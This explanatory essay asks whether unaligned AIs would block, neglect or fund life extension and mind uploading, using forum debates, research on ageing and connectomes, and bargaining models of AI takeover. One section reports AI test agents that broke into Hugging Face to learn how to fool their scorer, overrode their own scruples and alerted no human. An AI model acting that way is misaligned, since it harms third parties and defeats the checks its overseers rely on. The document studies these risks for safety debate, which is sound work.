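# Would unaligned AIs block life extension and mind uploading, or leave people behind?

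## The question and the exchange it comes from

Advanced AIs may one day do most of the world's work and own most of its wealth while pursuing goals that people did not choose for them. Would people in such a world live longer, or be able to run their minds on computers? The question came up in December 2023 in the comments under an essay on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about the dangers of AI. The essay argued that a struggle between humanity and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do most of what a human mind can do) would never look like a struggle to the people in it. The AGI would always be useful to somebody and always have an innocent explanation for its growing power, so people would never agree that it was time to act.

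In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, the forum user jacob_cannell also doubted that machines would turn on people suddenly. He expected a slower change in which people put AI everywhere and everyone, including politicians, comes to rely on AI assistants for every important decision. Growth accelerates and all seems well, yet there is "mysteriously little progress in uploading or life extension" and birth rates fall faster. After a few decades, AIs built from scratch control most of the economy, while biological humans live at its margins. He wrote that the AIs have no need to kill anyone, just as the United States has no need to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated island people. He considered this future a consolation prize, though not the worst possible outcome.

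He expects such a calm surface because, as he argues earlier in the same comment, an AI that plans far ahead gains from power and open options whatever it finally wants. An AI that shares people's goals and one that does not would therefore take much the same first steps, and an observer could not tell them apart. Another participant thought this slightly overstated, since an AI that shared people's goals would sometimes pass up power to avoid friction. Still, if the premise is roughly right, the stalled research is one of the few things in the story that might hint to people that something is wrong.

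Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on forecasts of AI progress, replied directly to jacob_cannell. He agreed that people would adopt AI broadly and by small steps. He found the rest unrealistic. When AIs begin to influence culture, he wrote, nobody will need a conspiracy to explain it: the change will look like ordinary cultural drift, mostly decentralised, open to view and the product of "pretty banal motives". Even AIs whose goals differ from ours would probably not be "out to get us". He did not anticipate that they would block funding for uploading and life extension, "although maybe that could happen". Human influence could shrink in relative terms without any of this, as AIs grow more autonomous, gain legal independence and suit the modern world better than people do. Later in the thread he compared the process to the way young people push the world in directions that old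 people dislike. (A third participant asked why people would not simply train rival AIs that take no cut.)

The two men disagree less than the reply suggests, because the first commenter never says that AIs block anything. He predicts slow progress, and his word "mysteriously" suggests a hidden cause, which is what Barnett responds to. Barnett may well have read it correctly. In the story, politicians take their decisions from AI assistants that only appear to do all the right things, so a puzzling gap in medicine does suggest that someone is deliberately holding it back. But the sentence would also be true if the AIs were just uninterested and people didn't understand why progress was slow.

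### Terms

An *unaligned AI* is an AI whose own goals differ from those of the people it deals with. It need not be hostile to them, just as a shopkeeper can have different goals from his customers without being hostile to them. An *AI economy* is one in which AIs do most of the work and own or control most of the wealth. The *human share* is the fraction of the world's wealth or income that belongs to humans, and Barnett's forecast is mainly about this number. People can grow richer even as their share falls, if the total grows fast enough.

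*Life extension* is medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing, rather than only curing single diseases. *Uploading* means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind on a computer. A mind run this way is an *upload*.

Life extension and mind uploading have little science in common, but jacob_cannell links them for personal as well as theoretical reasons. He has written of his wish "to transcend mortality and biology" and to become a mind that does not depend on any particular body. When a participant in the 2023 thread found the aim of defeating death uninspiring, jacob_cannell replied that suffering, disease and death all come from the mind's dependence on its present biological material. He agreed that an endless life without release from this dependence would be a poor one. He also held that a future full of conscious and deserving AIs would still be a consolation prize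 if it could not help biological humans. On this view, whether people gain these two technologies shows whether they share in the future or only hand it over to AIs.

In his scenario, uploading could also let some humans take part in the new economy on something closer to equal terms with the AIs built from scratch that end up with it. An upload would be a digital mind too, and could in principle run faster than a brain and exist in several copies. Life extension would only keep people alive as biological humans, with whatever influence they had left.

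### Blocking, neglect and provision

If an AI economy arrives, research into either technology could go three ways.

*Blocking* means that AIs deliberately act to stop or slow research that would otherwise go ahead. They might lobby for a ban, buy a promising laboratory and close it, or give a health minister advice they know is false.

*Neglect* means that the research does not happen because nobody with resources wants it enough to pay for it. This can happen without a plan or secrecy, but only if the people who want longer lives lack the money and the AIs that have it want other things.

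*Provision* means that AIs carry out the research, for pay or out of concern for people. An AI that doesn't care how long humans live can still run a clinic for patients who can pay.

The difference between blocking and neglect depends on intent and can be slight. Suppose a government asks its AI assistant how to spend a research budget, and the assistant leaves ageing off the list. If it did so to keep people from living longer, that is blocking. If it ranked the options by some other standard and ageing came out low, that is closer to neglect, though ageing research goes unfunded either way. AIs could also treat the two technologies differently, for example by selling treatments for ageing while obstructing uploading, or the reverse. And fully funded research can still fail because the biology is hard, in which case none of the three labels applies.

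The end of the first comment, where people live at the margins of an economy that others own, fits neglect well, but the middle fits it badly. In jacob_cannell's order of events, the research is already stalling while growth booms and before AIs control most of the wealth. People still have money in those decades, and many of them would presumably spend it on not dying. Neglect cannot easily explain a shortage of research that rich customers want. Either the AIs are steering funds away from it, which is blocking, or the science is harder than the boom would lead one to expect. The early phase therefore suggests blocking more than neglect, though jacob_cannell never claims that AIs block the research.

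In his reply, Barnett says unaligned AIs are unlikely to block these technologies. He describes people losing influence, which could leave them neglected, though he does not predict that either. But elsewhere on the forum, explaining why he would not halt AI research, he lists "a large reduction in global mortality" among the benefits he expects from AGI, and adds that without it most people now alive would probably die and leave a poorer world to the next generation. This comes close to predicting that people would get life extension, but mortality could also fall a long way through cures for single diseases, and he does not say who would do the research or why.

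The same comments reveal a disagreement about timing. Barnett places the main risks late, well after humans have gradually handed control to AIs and retired from most work. The medical gains would have to come early, at least if they are to help people alive today. In the rival forecast, those gains fail to appear even in the good years. Observable facts could therefore distinguish the two forecasts long before anyone could settle what the AIs wanted. A boom with a steep fall in deaths from old age would count against the rival forecast, while a boom without one would at least need explaining on Barnett's view.

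### Where life extension stands

To judge whether progress is strangely slow, we need a rough idea of how fast it goes when no AI can influence it.

An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years, so curing a single disease extends life less than people tend to expect. A patient who escapes cancer at 80 soon faces heart disease, stroke or dementia. Demographers have long estimated that ending all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in a rich country. Life extension would have to slow the rise in risk itself by acting on processes that drive many diseases at once, such as the build-up of worn-out cells or the gradual disorder in how cells switch their genes on and off.

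In mice this works to a degree. American researchers reported in 2009 that rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system in transplant patients, lengthened the lives of mice that first received it at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in humans. The human evidence is much weaker. In 2019 a drug from the company resTORbio that acts on the same pathway failed to prevent respiratory illness in a late-stage trial in older people. The PEARL trial, published in 2025, gave healthy older adults either a placebo or one of two low weekly doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. The drug did not significantly change the main outcome, fat around the organs, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. The trial was too small and too short to detect an effect on lifespan.

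A more ambitious approach tries to return cells to a younger state. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Life Biosciences to begin a first human trial of a gene therapy that switches on three of the genes that can turn an adult cell back towards an embryonic one in the laboratory. The trial will test whether the therapy is safe when given in the eye to patients with glaucoma or a stroke of the optic nerve. If it succeeds, researchers will know that human tissue can be partly rejuvenated. That would be substantial progress, but they would still be far from treating a whole body.

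The best-known plan for testing a drug against ageing itself is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). Its designers want to give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years to see whether it delays age-related diseases as a group. They proposed the trial about a decade ago, and by 2025 they had still not raised all of the tens of millions of dollars it would cost. Metformin has long been off patent, so no company stands to earn much from a good result. Life extension is therefore already neglected in an economy that humans own entirely, and there is no need to suppose that anyone is secretly blocking it.

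Leaders of AI companies expect the pace to change. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that it would become possible "to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", and in an earlier essay he hoped that people might eventually live as long as they want. He has a commercial interest in the claim, and the first forecast is about disease, much of which could be cured without any change in ageing. AIs could find candidate drugs very quickly, but trials would still take years if they had to wait for people to fall ill or die. Regulators could accept a measurement in the blood or cells as a substitute, but they had not accepted any such measure of ageing by the start of 2026.

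### Where uploading stands

To upload someone, technicians would have to preserve the brain before it decays, then cut or image it finely enough to see the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other). They would then have to trace every neuron through the images and work out from its shape and chemistry how it behaves. Finally, they would have to simulate the whole brain on a computer and give it something to see and hear.

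The premise is that memory and personality reside in lasting physical structure. Some ordinary medical evidence supports this, since people whose brains stop showing electrical activity under deep anaesthesia or extreme cold wake up with their memories and personalities intact. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, about 70 per cent of whom agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on such structure. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that memories could in principle be recovered from a well-preserved brain was about 40 per cent.

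Mapping has advanced furthest. A map of every neuron and its synapses is called a *connectome*. The state of the field by late 2025 was roughly as follows.

| Animal | Neurons | Extent of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in the female brain; about 166,000 in the male brain and nerve cord | Whole female brain, 2024; whole male central nervous system, 2025 |
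| Mouse | About 70 million | About one cubic millimetre of a brain of roughly 500, 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of a brain of roughly 1.2 million, 2024 |

The MICrONS consortium's mouse sample contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. The human fragment filled 1.4 petabytes of storage. At that rate, a whole human brain would need about 1.7 million petabytes.

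Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's wiring for four decades, but by 2025 nobody had used it to build a simulation with the full behaviour of the living worm. The best attempt to simulate a whole brain on the scale of an insect is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which uses the fly connectome to simulate more than 125,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals that reach it, slowly loses charge, and fires when the sum passes a threshold. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments on live flies confirmed most of the predictions the team tested. This is impressive for such a crude model, which treats all neurons as electrically alike, leaves out hormones and most other slow chemical signals, and does not learn. In 2026, even advocates of uploading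 still wrote of uploading a fly as something yet to be done.

The wiring leaves out mostly molecular information. How a neuron responds to a signal depends on the receptors and channels in its outer membrane, and an ordinary electron microscope image does not show which kinds are where. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a discussion of one plan for human uploading, and its participants included Anders Sandberg, co-author of a 2008 roadmap for the field. One participant named this problem as the main thing that might make the plan fail, because technicians would need to attach a readable label, or barcode, to each type of membrane protein.

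Researchers also disagree about how much of this detail matters. Some think brains use dozens of neurons for operations that a computer could do in a single step, so someone who understood those operations could leave out most of the biology. Sceptics reply that simplifying safely requires a deep understanding of the brain, which scanning alone does not provide. They add that each simplification makes the result less like the person and more like a new AI based on them. Their point matters for whether people would be left behind, because an AI economy might produce great numbers of brain-inspired minds without uploading a single person.

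Cost is the other obstacle. In a 2023 report, Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated that a connectome of one mouse brain would cost billions of dollars. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme the same year to develop the necessary tools, with $150 million over five years. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory that works on protein barcodes, hopes to bring the cost for a mouse down to about $100 million. There is no comparable engineering estimate for a human brain, but the cost per neuron gives a sense of scale. At $7 billion, a mouse connectome would cost $100 per neuron, and a human one at the same rate would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron, and all these sums cover only the map.

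The neuroscientists in the 2025 survey also guessed when the first full emulations would arrive. Their median answers were around 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. If they are right, several decades without a human upload would not be surprising in itself. It is puzzling in jacob_cannell's scenario because of the surrounding boom. The female fly map took an estimated 33 person-years of checking and correcting the software's tracing, and such labour would become cheap in an economy full of capable AIs. Even in that boom, there might be ordinary reasons for a slow search for the right protein labels, or for a trial that has to last six years. It would be much harder to find an ordinary reason for the tracing not being done.

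## Malice, rivalry and indifference

If AIs did not do that tracing during a boom, many people would conclude that the machines had something against them. Barnett thinks unaligned AIs probably would not be "out to get us", but the phrase can mean at least three things, and ruling out one does not rule out the others.

*Malice* means wanting to harm people for its own sake, as someone with a grudge does. *Rivalry* means harming people because they stand in the way of a goal. An army that shells a hilltop wants the hill, and would be equally satisfied if the defenders left. *Indifference* means harming people as a side effect of pursuing something else, as a farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat harms the frogs without wanting to.

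These attitudes would lead AIs to treat medical research quite differently. Suppose a laboratory is close to a treatment for ageing. A malicious AI would shut it down because the treatment would do people good. An AI that regarded people as rivals would shut it down only if longer lives made them more of a nuisance, and might otherwise sell the laboratory equipment. An indifferent AI might force the laboratory to close by outbidding it for electricity, without knowing what the electricity was used for. Malice and rivalry can both lead an AI to block research, but outbidding a laboratory in this way would not count as blocking.

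Barnett himself made a similar distinction in a March 2024 comment, separating evil from harm that is a by-product of other aims and from harm that consists only in failing to help. A rich man who gives nothing to a hospital neglects its patients but does not attack them, even if some die for lack of a machine he could have bought. AIs could let billions of people die of old age in the same way. The distinction would make no difference to the dead, but it matters beforehand because people can hire an AI that merely has no wish to help them, but not one that wants them dead.

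Malice seems unlikely because it requires a goal of harming people, and companies have no reason to train that goal into a product. A terrorist might, and an AI that learns from human writing could pick up human hatreds, so malice remains possible. But kindness also requires a goal that is about people. Companies do try to train it, with uncertain success, and if they fail, an AI is no more likely to become kind by accident than cruel. Anyone who dismisses malice for this reason has mostly given a reason to expect indifference, and still has to show that indifference is safe.

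### Why indifference could still be fatal

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that it is not safe at all. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for many years. He starts from a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". It simply has other uses for the atoms in a human body. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

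1. The AI is truly indifferent to people and to all other sentient life. Their survival adds nothing to the value of a plan, and their deaths take nothing away.
2. Whatever the AI does want, it can get more of it, or get it sooner, with more energy and matter.
3. People and the living world contain energy and matter, and they also depend on things that the AI would want to use, above all the sun.
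4. The AI can take all this for less than it yields.
5. Living people offer the AI nothing worth more than what it could make from the same materials.

The AI therefore takes the resources, and people die. Soares also assumes an AI so capable that nobody can stop it.

One objection is that Earth holds very little compared with the rest of the universe, so the AI might as well leave people alone and mine asteroids. Soares himself recalls, with a warning that he had not checked the calculation for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. Burning the whole living world would therefore yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in ten days. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's output, so an AI with collectors all around the sun would gather the same amount in less than a thousandth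 of a second.

Soares replies that the AI can take both the sun and the forests, so it only has to consider whether harvesting the living world yields more energy than it takes. An early boost in energy might also let the AI reach galaxies that would otherwise drift out of range as the universe expands. And if it surrounds the sun with collectors, Earth freezes even if the AI leaves the forests alone.

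He uses farm animals to discuss whether living people would be valuable to an AI. Horse numbers fell steeply after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. Cows have done better, but he thinks this is largely because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful. In his view, a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a human's atoms into a better trading partner. He also gives rivalry as a reason, since people who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another.

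So Soares agrees with Barnett that AIs need not hate anyone, and denies that people would be any safer for it.

His conclusion follows from the premises, but several of them are open to doubt. An AI with a modest goal, such as keeping a set of factories running, might gain nothing from a second star, let alone from the energy in a forest. The claim that an AI would gain more than it lost by taking resources is more plausible for a single AI with no equals than for an AI in the world Barnett describes, where many AIs hold property under common laws. An AI that stripped the land there would be robbing other AIs as well as people, and would face the losses that come with a fight.

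Most of the argument depends on the AI being totally indifferent to people. In a comment under the post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. Earth receives about half a billionth of the sun's output, so the sunlight an AI would give up by leaving Earth its present share is near the upper end of Christiano's range. A totally indifferent AI would still take that gain, because it would have no reason not to, but even very slight concern for people could change its decision. Soares replied that his argument had assumed total indifference, and that the case for expecting human extinction needs a further argument that AIs will not care about people at all. He then added a note saying so at the top of the post.

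Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, but he thought the most likely cause was war between AIs. Getting resources a few days sooner would hardly matter to AIs as a whole, but it could matter enormously to one AI power fighting another, and either might strip land that people live on in order to win. People would then die because neither side cared about them. A later commenter guessed that a takeover by unaligned AIs would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, including a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. He afterwards edited his comment to say that he thought both outcomes notably less likely. These figures are personal guesses that are easily revised, and all are conditional on a takeover, which Barnett does not expect to happen suddenly or by force.

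### The Sentinelese comparison

jacob_cannell's scenario has no war and no seizure of the sun. His AIs leave people alone, as the United States leaves the Sentinelese alone.

The Sentinelese survive because they are protected as well as because others are indifferent to them. Americans have no quarrel with them and no use for their island, but the island also belongs to India, which forbids outsiders to go near it, partly because an ordinary infection could kill people who have never been exposed to it. The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, had no such protection. There were several thousand of them when the British founded a settlement there in 1858, and about a century later around twenty were left. The British were far stronger and had no need to kill them, but most died of diseases that the settlers unintentionally spread.

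A participant in the 2023 thread raised another weakness in the comparison by quoting Andrew Critch, a researcher on the risks of many interacting AIs. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021, contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person or machine is the cause. In the quoted passage, machines gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines do not, such as "arable land, drinking water, atmospheric oxygen". Americans and Sentinelese breathe the same air, so whatever the United States does to keep its own air breathable also protects the islanders, even if no one thinks of them. People could not count on the same accidental protection from AIs, which do not need breathable air.

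Critch and David Krueger had already worked out the reasoning in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They consider AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could stop even if all of them agreed to try. Humans can live only within narrow limits of temperature and radiation, and they need breathable air, liquid water and food they can digest. Machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. If unstoppable changes to the Earth keep compounding, the planet will probably stop meeting one of these human needs eventually. Critch and Krueger argue that any particular route to disaster is unlikely, but that there are a great many routes. They compare a world remade by such an AI, with no effort to make it safe, to a planet picked at random, on which a human would almost certainly die.

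The comparison to a random planet may overstate the danger, because an AI economy would start from this planet, where people own most of the land and have laws against poisoning the water. Critch and Krueger partly allow for this. They say that more and better coordinated safety work would lower the risk, but that nobody can tell by how much without a rigorous theory.

Property rights would also protect some of the things on Critch's list much better than others. A farmer can keep his land, or sell it and buy food with the money, but the atmosphere has no owner who could refuse to sell it. Shortages of farmland and water would also strike some regions before others, which matters if the question is whether anyone would survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. People live far apart, and some depend much less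 than others on modern infrastructure, so anyone who predicts extinction has to name a further mechanism that reaches all the survivors, such as a change in the air or the climate.

People are unlikely to run out of oxygen in the near term. At today's rate of burning, using up the oxygen in the air would take roughly thirty thousand years, even if the fuel lasted. If energy use kept doubling, heat would become a problem much sooner, because almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After six doublings, energy use would be roughly one per cent of that sunlight, enough to warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added so far. After ten doublings, it would be about 17 per cent, and most of the world would be too hot to live in.

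Machines could avoid much of this by running on sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, or by moving their industry into space. They would need a reason to do so, and running better when cooler may be reason enough for a while. Christiano likewise thought that rapid industrial growth wrecking the climate was both more plausible and more important than collectors blocking the sun.

Barnett responds to such fears by arguing that the economy would have to grow enormously before the Earth was dismantled, and that people could pay for a habitat shielded from whatever goes on outside.

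The appeal to economic time is the weaker answer. If the economy doubled every year, an event ten doublings away would be only a decade off, so something remote in economic time could still happen within the lifetimes of today's schoolchildren. The planet could also become too hot for people long before anyone had a reason to dismantle it.

The shielded habitat is a better answer, because it would protect people from both heat and foul air, and astronauts already live in a small, crude version of one. If habitats can be built at a price people can afford, they could pay to survive the threat Critch describes. But they would need to have money at the time, which the Sentinelese do not, and the AIs would have to respect what people owned.

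### The Hugging Face break-in

AI systems have already done harm without hostility. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders study the records. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

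*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In less than a week they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Their main motive was trivial. Many of the agents had problems that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They quickly found a way to cheat that gave them the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped to use data held by Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts,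 and 21 mentioned helping their fellow agents. The motives listed do not include a wish to hurt Hugging Face or its users. The investigators had an AI sort these motives and did not have time to check its work carefully.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Because it did not read their records, they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the break-in was pointless even for their own goals.

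The agents broke into Hugging Face on purpose because it had something they wanted, not because it was an enemy or much of an obstacle. The case is therefore closer to Soares's picture, in which people happen to be made of useful material, than to Critch's, in which machines pollute the air while busy with something else. The harm was incidental to the agents' goal. They wanted a better test score, which fits Barnett's phrase "pretty banal motives" very well, but the company still had to deal with hundreds of intruders.

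Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents often recognised they were out of bounds. One refused to take part. Another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. One that recognised the attack as outside its task reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no case in which an agent alerted a human. These agents were evidently less indifferent than the AI in Soares's argument. They had something that worked like a conscience, but they usually overrode it for a small gain or the hope of one.

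The details may be unreliable because GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. The model also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the same title as the report, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), he had no strong reason to suspect sabotage by the AI assistants this time, but expects that to change.

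OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models had reduced safeguards. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The case therefore doesn't show whether AIs like these would kill for a resource. The cooperation among hundreds of agents also doesn't show that AIs in general would unite against people, since about 95 per cent of them were copies of a single model working on similar problems.

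Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, finds the case much more alarming than its minor motive might suggest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and she thinks they could easily have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool people. A later group might keep a secret foothold inside an AI company and draw newer models into it, while the company handed over more and more of its work. She expects leading agents to be able to establish such a foothold within about six months.

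Cotra's sequence doesn't require malice, but it does require AIs that want something more lasting than a passing score. The evidence that they do is mixed. Most of what the agents did was aimed at passing the test, but some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. Some also handed over their work when their time was running out, so the joint project outlasted the agents that began it.

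The agents also had little to lose. They owned nothing and had no customers, and most would have stopped running within days whatever they did. An AI that held property and wanted to keep it would have reasons for restraint that these agents lacked. It would also have much more to gain from a successful theft.

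## The argument that unaligned AIs would trade rather than seize

Barnett argues that an unaligned AI with a job and property to lose would usually have no good reason to attack anyone. He made this case most fully in 2024, starting from Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Barnett pointed out that an AI might do this because it shares the person's values, or simply because the person pays it. Some readers objected that an AI working only for pay is still misaligned, but Barnett's main claim does not depend on whether such an AI is called aligned.

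The argument has five premises:

1. An AI can get what it wants by earning and owning. An AI that wants only paperclips can work for a wage and buy paperclips.
2. Trying to take over is risky and wasteful. The plan may fail, every extra ally makes a leak more likely, and fighting destroys things that both sides could have used.
3. Many AIs compete, and no single one can overpower the rest. An AI that set out to conquer the world would have to conquer the other AIs too.
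4. AIs want stable law, because without it they cannot make long-term plans or be sure of keeping what they own.
5. AIs become obsolete too. An AI that helps to rob people because they are outdated helps to create a norm under which newer AIs could rob it.

If all this is right, most unaligned AIs would leave people's property alone, and people could live on it after their labour had lost its value. Barnett does not claim to be certain, and told one critic that he puts the chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5 per cent, assuming that AI transforms the world this century. After making this argument, he co-founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he now has a commercial interest in the hopeful answer.

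His colleague Guive Assadi gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026. Assadi is Mechanize's chief of staff (Filan 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*).

### Earning instead of seizing

One critic disputed the claim that earning is enough. He imagined an AI that could buy 10^18 paperclips lawfully but could make 10^22 if it ruled the world, and thought it would prefer to attempt a takeover even with only a 10 per cent chance of success. If the AI cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it would accept any chance better than one in ten thousand.

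Barnett answered that he saw no reason to expect such a gap, since the United States does better by trading with small countries than it would by invading them. But an AI that lawfully owned one ten-thousandth of everything would face such a gap. It would have much to gain from conquest, but it might be one of thousands of similar size, and its chance of beating all the others could be far below one in ten thousand. Barnett's reply therefore depends on the premise about competition among AIs.

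Whether an AI would trade or seize also depends on its attitude to risk. Barnett has said that he would rather have a 99 per cent chance of controlling 1 per cent of the universe than a 10 per cent chance of controlling 90 per cent, although the second option is worth about nine times as much on average. An AI that valued each extra star a little less than the last might make the same choice. Nobody knows whether training will produce such AIs.

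Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pressed the objection in an exchange under Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). If an AI can make more paperclips by owning property than by owning nothing, he wrote, it may make more still by owning property and secretly starting a pandemic, since machines don't fall ill. He imagined an AI under contract with people who were doing their part badly. Killing them would double its wealth, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would rise by a fifth.

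Barnett replied that in the near term a pandemic would cause a recession and the survivors would retaliate. Later, he said, people would be too weak to retaliate but also too unimportant to be worth attacking. He asked how often hunter-gatherers get in the way of anyone's plans today. This is a good answer to the fear that AIs would attack people as rivals, but a poor one to the fear that AIs would want what people have, because hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers who had little reason to fear them.

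### Comparative advantage, ants and farm animals

Some optimists add that AIs would always want to buy human work. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or paint 100 walls in a day, while a person can write one report or paint ten walls. To paint a wall, the machine gives up one report, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. If the machine trades half a report for each wall, it gets ten walls for five reports instead of giving up ten to paint them itself, and the person ends the day with five reports instead of the one they could have written.

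Yudkowsky has argued that this does not guarantee anyone's survival. The principle compares trade with no trade, assuming both sides keep what they have. It does not show that trade is more profitable than theft, or that wages will cover the cost of food. In the example, a tenth of a machine could also paint ten walls a day. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could run more than a tenth of a machine, an AI that could take them would gain more by replacing the person than by hiring him.

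The principle is sound, but it gives little protection to people whose upkeep costs more than they can earn. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks AIs would be unwise to rob people who own property, even if those people did no work.

A common objection to the idea that AIs would trade with people is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting, argued, in Assadi's summary, that this is mainly because we can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if we could tell them what we wanted and offer them something in return. AIs and people can already talk to each other, so this obstacle to trade doesn't apply to them.

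A critic of Grace's essay answered that an AI with overwhelming force might offer "trade" on a slave owner's terms, giving people just enough food to keep working and no other way to live. Slave owners could talk to their slaves, so a common language may make a bargain possible, but it doesn't give the stronger side a reason to make a fair one.

Farm animals raise the same worry, since they are valuable to people and often live badly because of it. Barnett thinks the comparison fails because animals cannot sign contracts and do not belong to a shared legal system or culture. He asks why people don't rob pensioners and small nations if power alone decides how they treat others. A reader who agreed with most of his argument countered that Europeans in the sixteenth-century Americas often took land by force, even though they could negotiate with the owners and buy large tracts for a few manufactured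 goods. The owners could make agreements, but they had no standing in a legal system that the Europeans felt bound to respect. Pensioners do have that standing, so the comparison with them holds only to the extent that the law would protect people among AIs.

### What a fight is worth

The claim that takeover is wasteful has a well-known mathematical form. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all, given that war destroys things they could have divided. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human abilities.

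Suppose AIs and humans are dividing all wealth, counted as 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side pays a cost. AIs would win with probability 0.6, and a fight would cost them 0.05 and cost humans 0.10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 to the AIs and 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30 to humans. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the AIs between 0.55 and 0.70. This range of deals is called the *bargaining range*, and its width, 0.15, is the sum of the two costs.

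Goldstein writes the cost as a single fraction *d* of the total that war destroys, so that war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to a side that wins with probability *p*. With even odds and a fifth of everything destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from war and would accept any share from 0.4 to 0.6. (His paper misprints the upper limit, which should be 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).)

Peace is always possible in this simple model, but it is not always generous:

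| Chance that AIs win | Cost to AIs | Cost to humans | Human share under a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 30% to 45% |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.99% to 1.01% |
| 1.00 | 0.00001 | any | 0% to 0.001% |

If the AIs have a 99 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose very little by fighting, peace is still better than war, but people get about 1 per cent of what is at stake. If the AIs are certain to win, people can get no more than the AIs would lose by fighting.

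Barnett has made the same point by considering what AIs would gain from theft. If people own only 0.001 per cent of all wealth, AIs can gain at most that much by stealing it, so theft is worthwhile only if it costs them less. World household wealth is now very roughly $500 trillion, and 0.001 per cent of it is $5 billion, or about two days of American military spending. Almost any war would cost more. But AIs would presumably use the cheapest method available, which might be changing the tax code if they already ran the courts and the tax office.

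The calculation also implies that people would be in most danger while they were still rich. Suppose people own 40 per cent of everything when the AIs' chance of winning reaches 0.99. The AIs then gain by fighting unless people give up nearly all of that share. Peace in the model therefore requires people to transfer wealth to the AIs until the division of wealth roughly matches the division of power.

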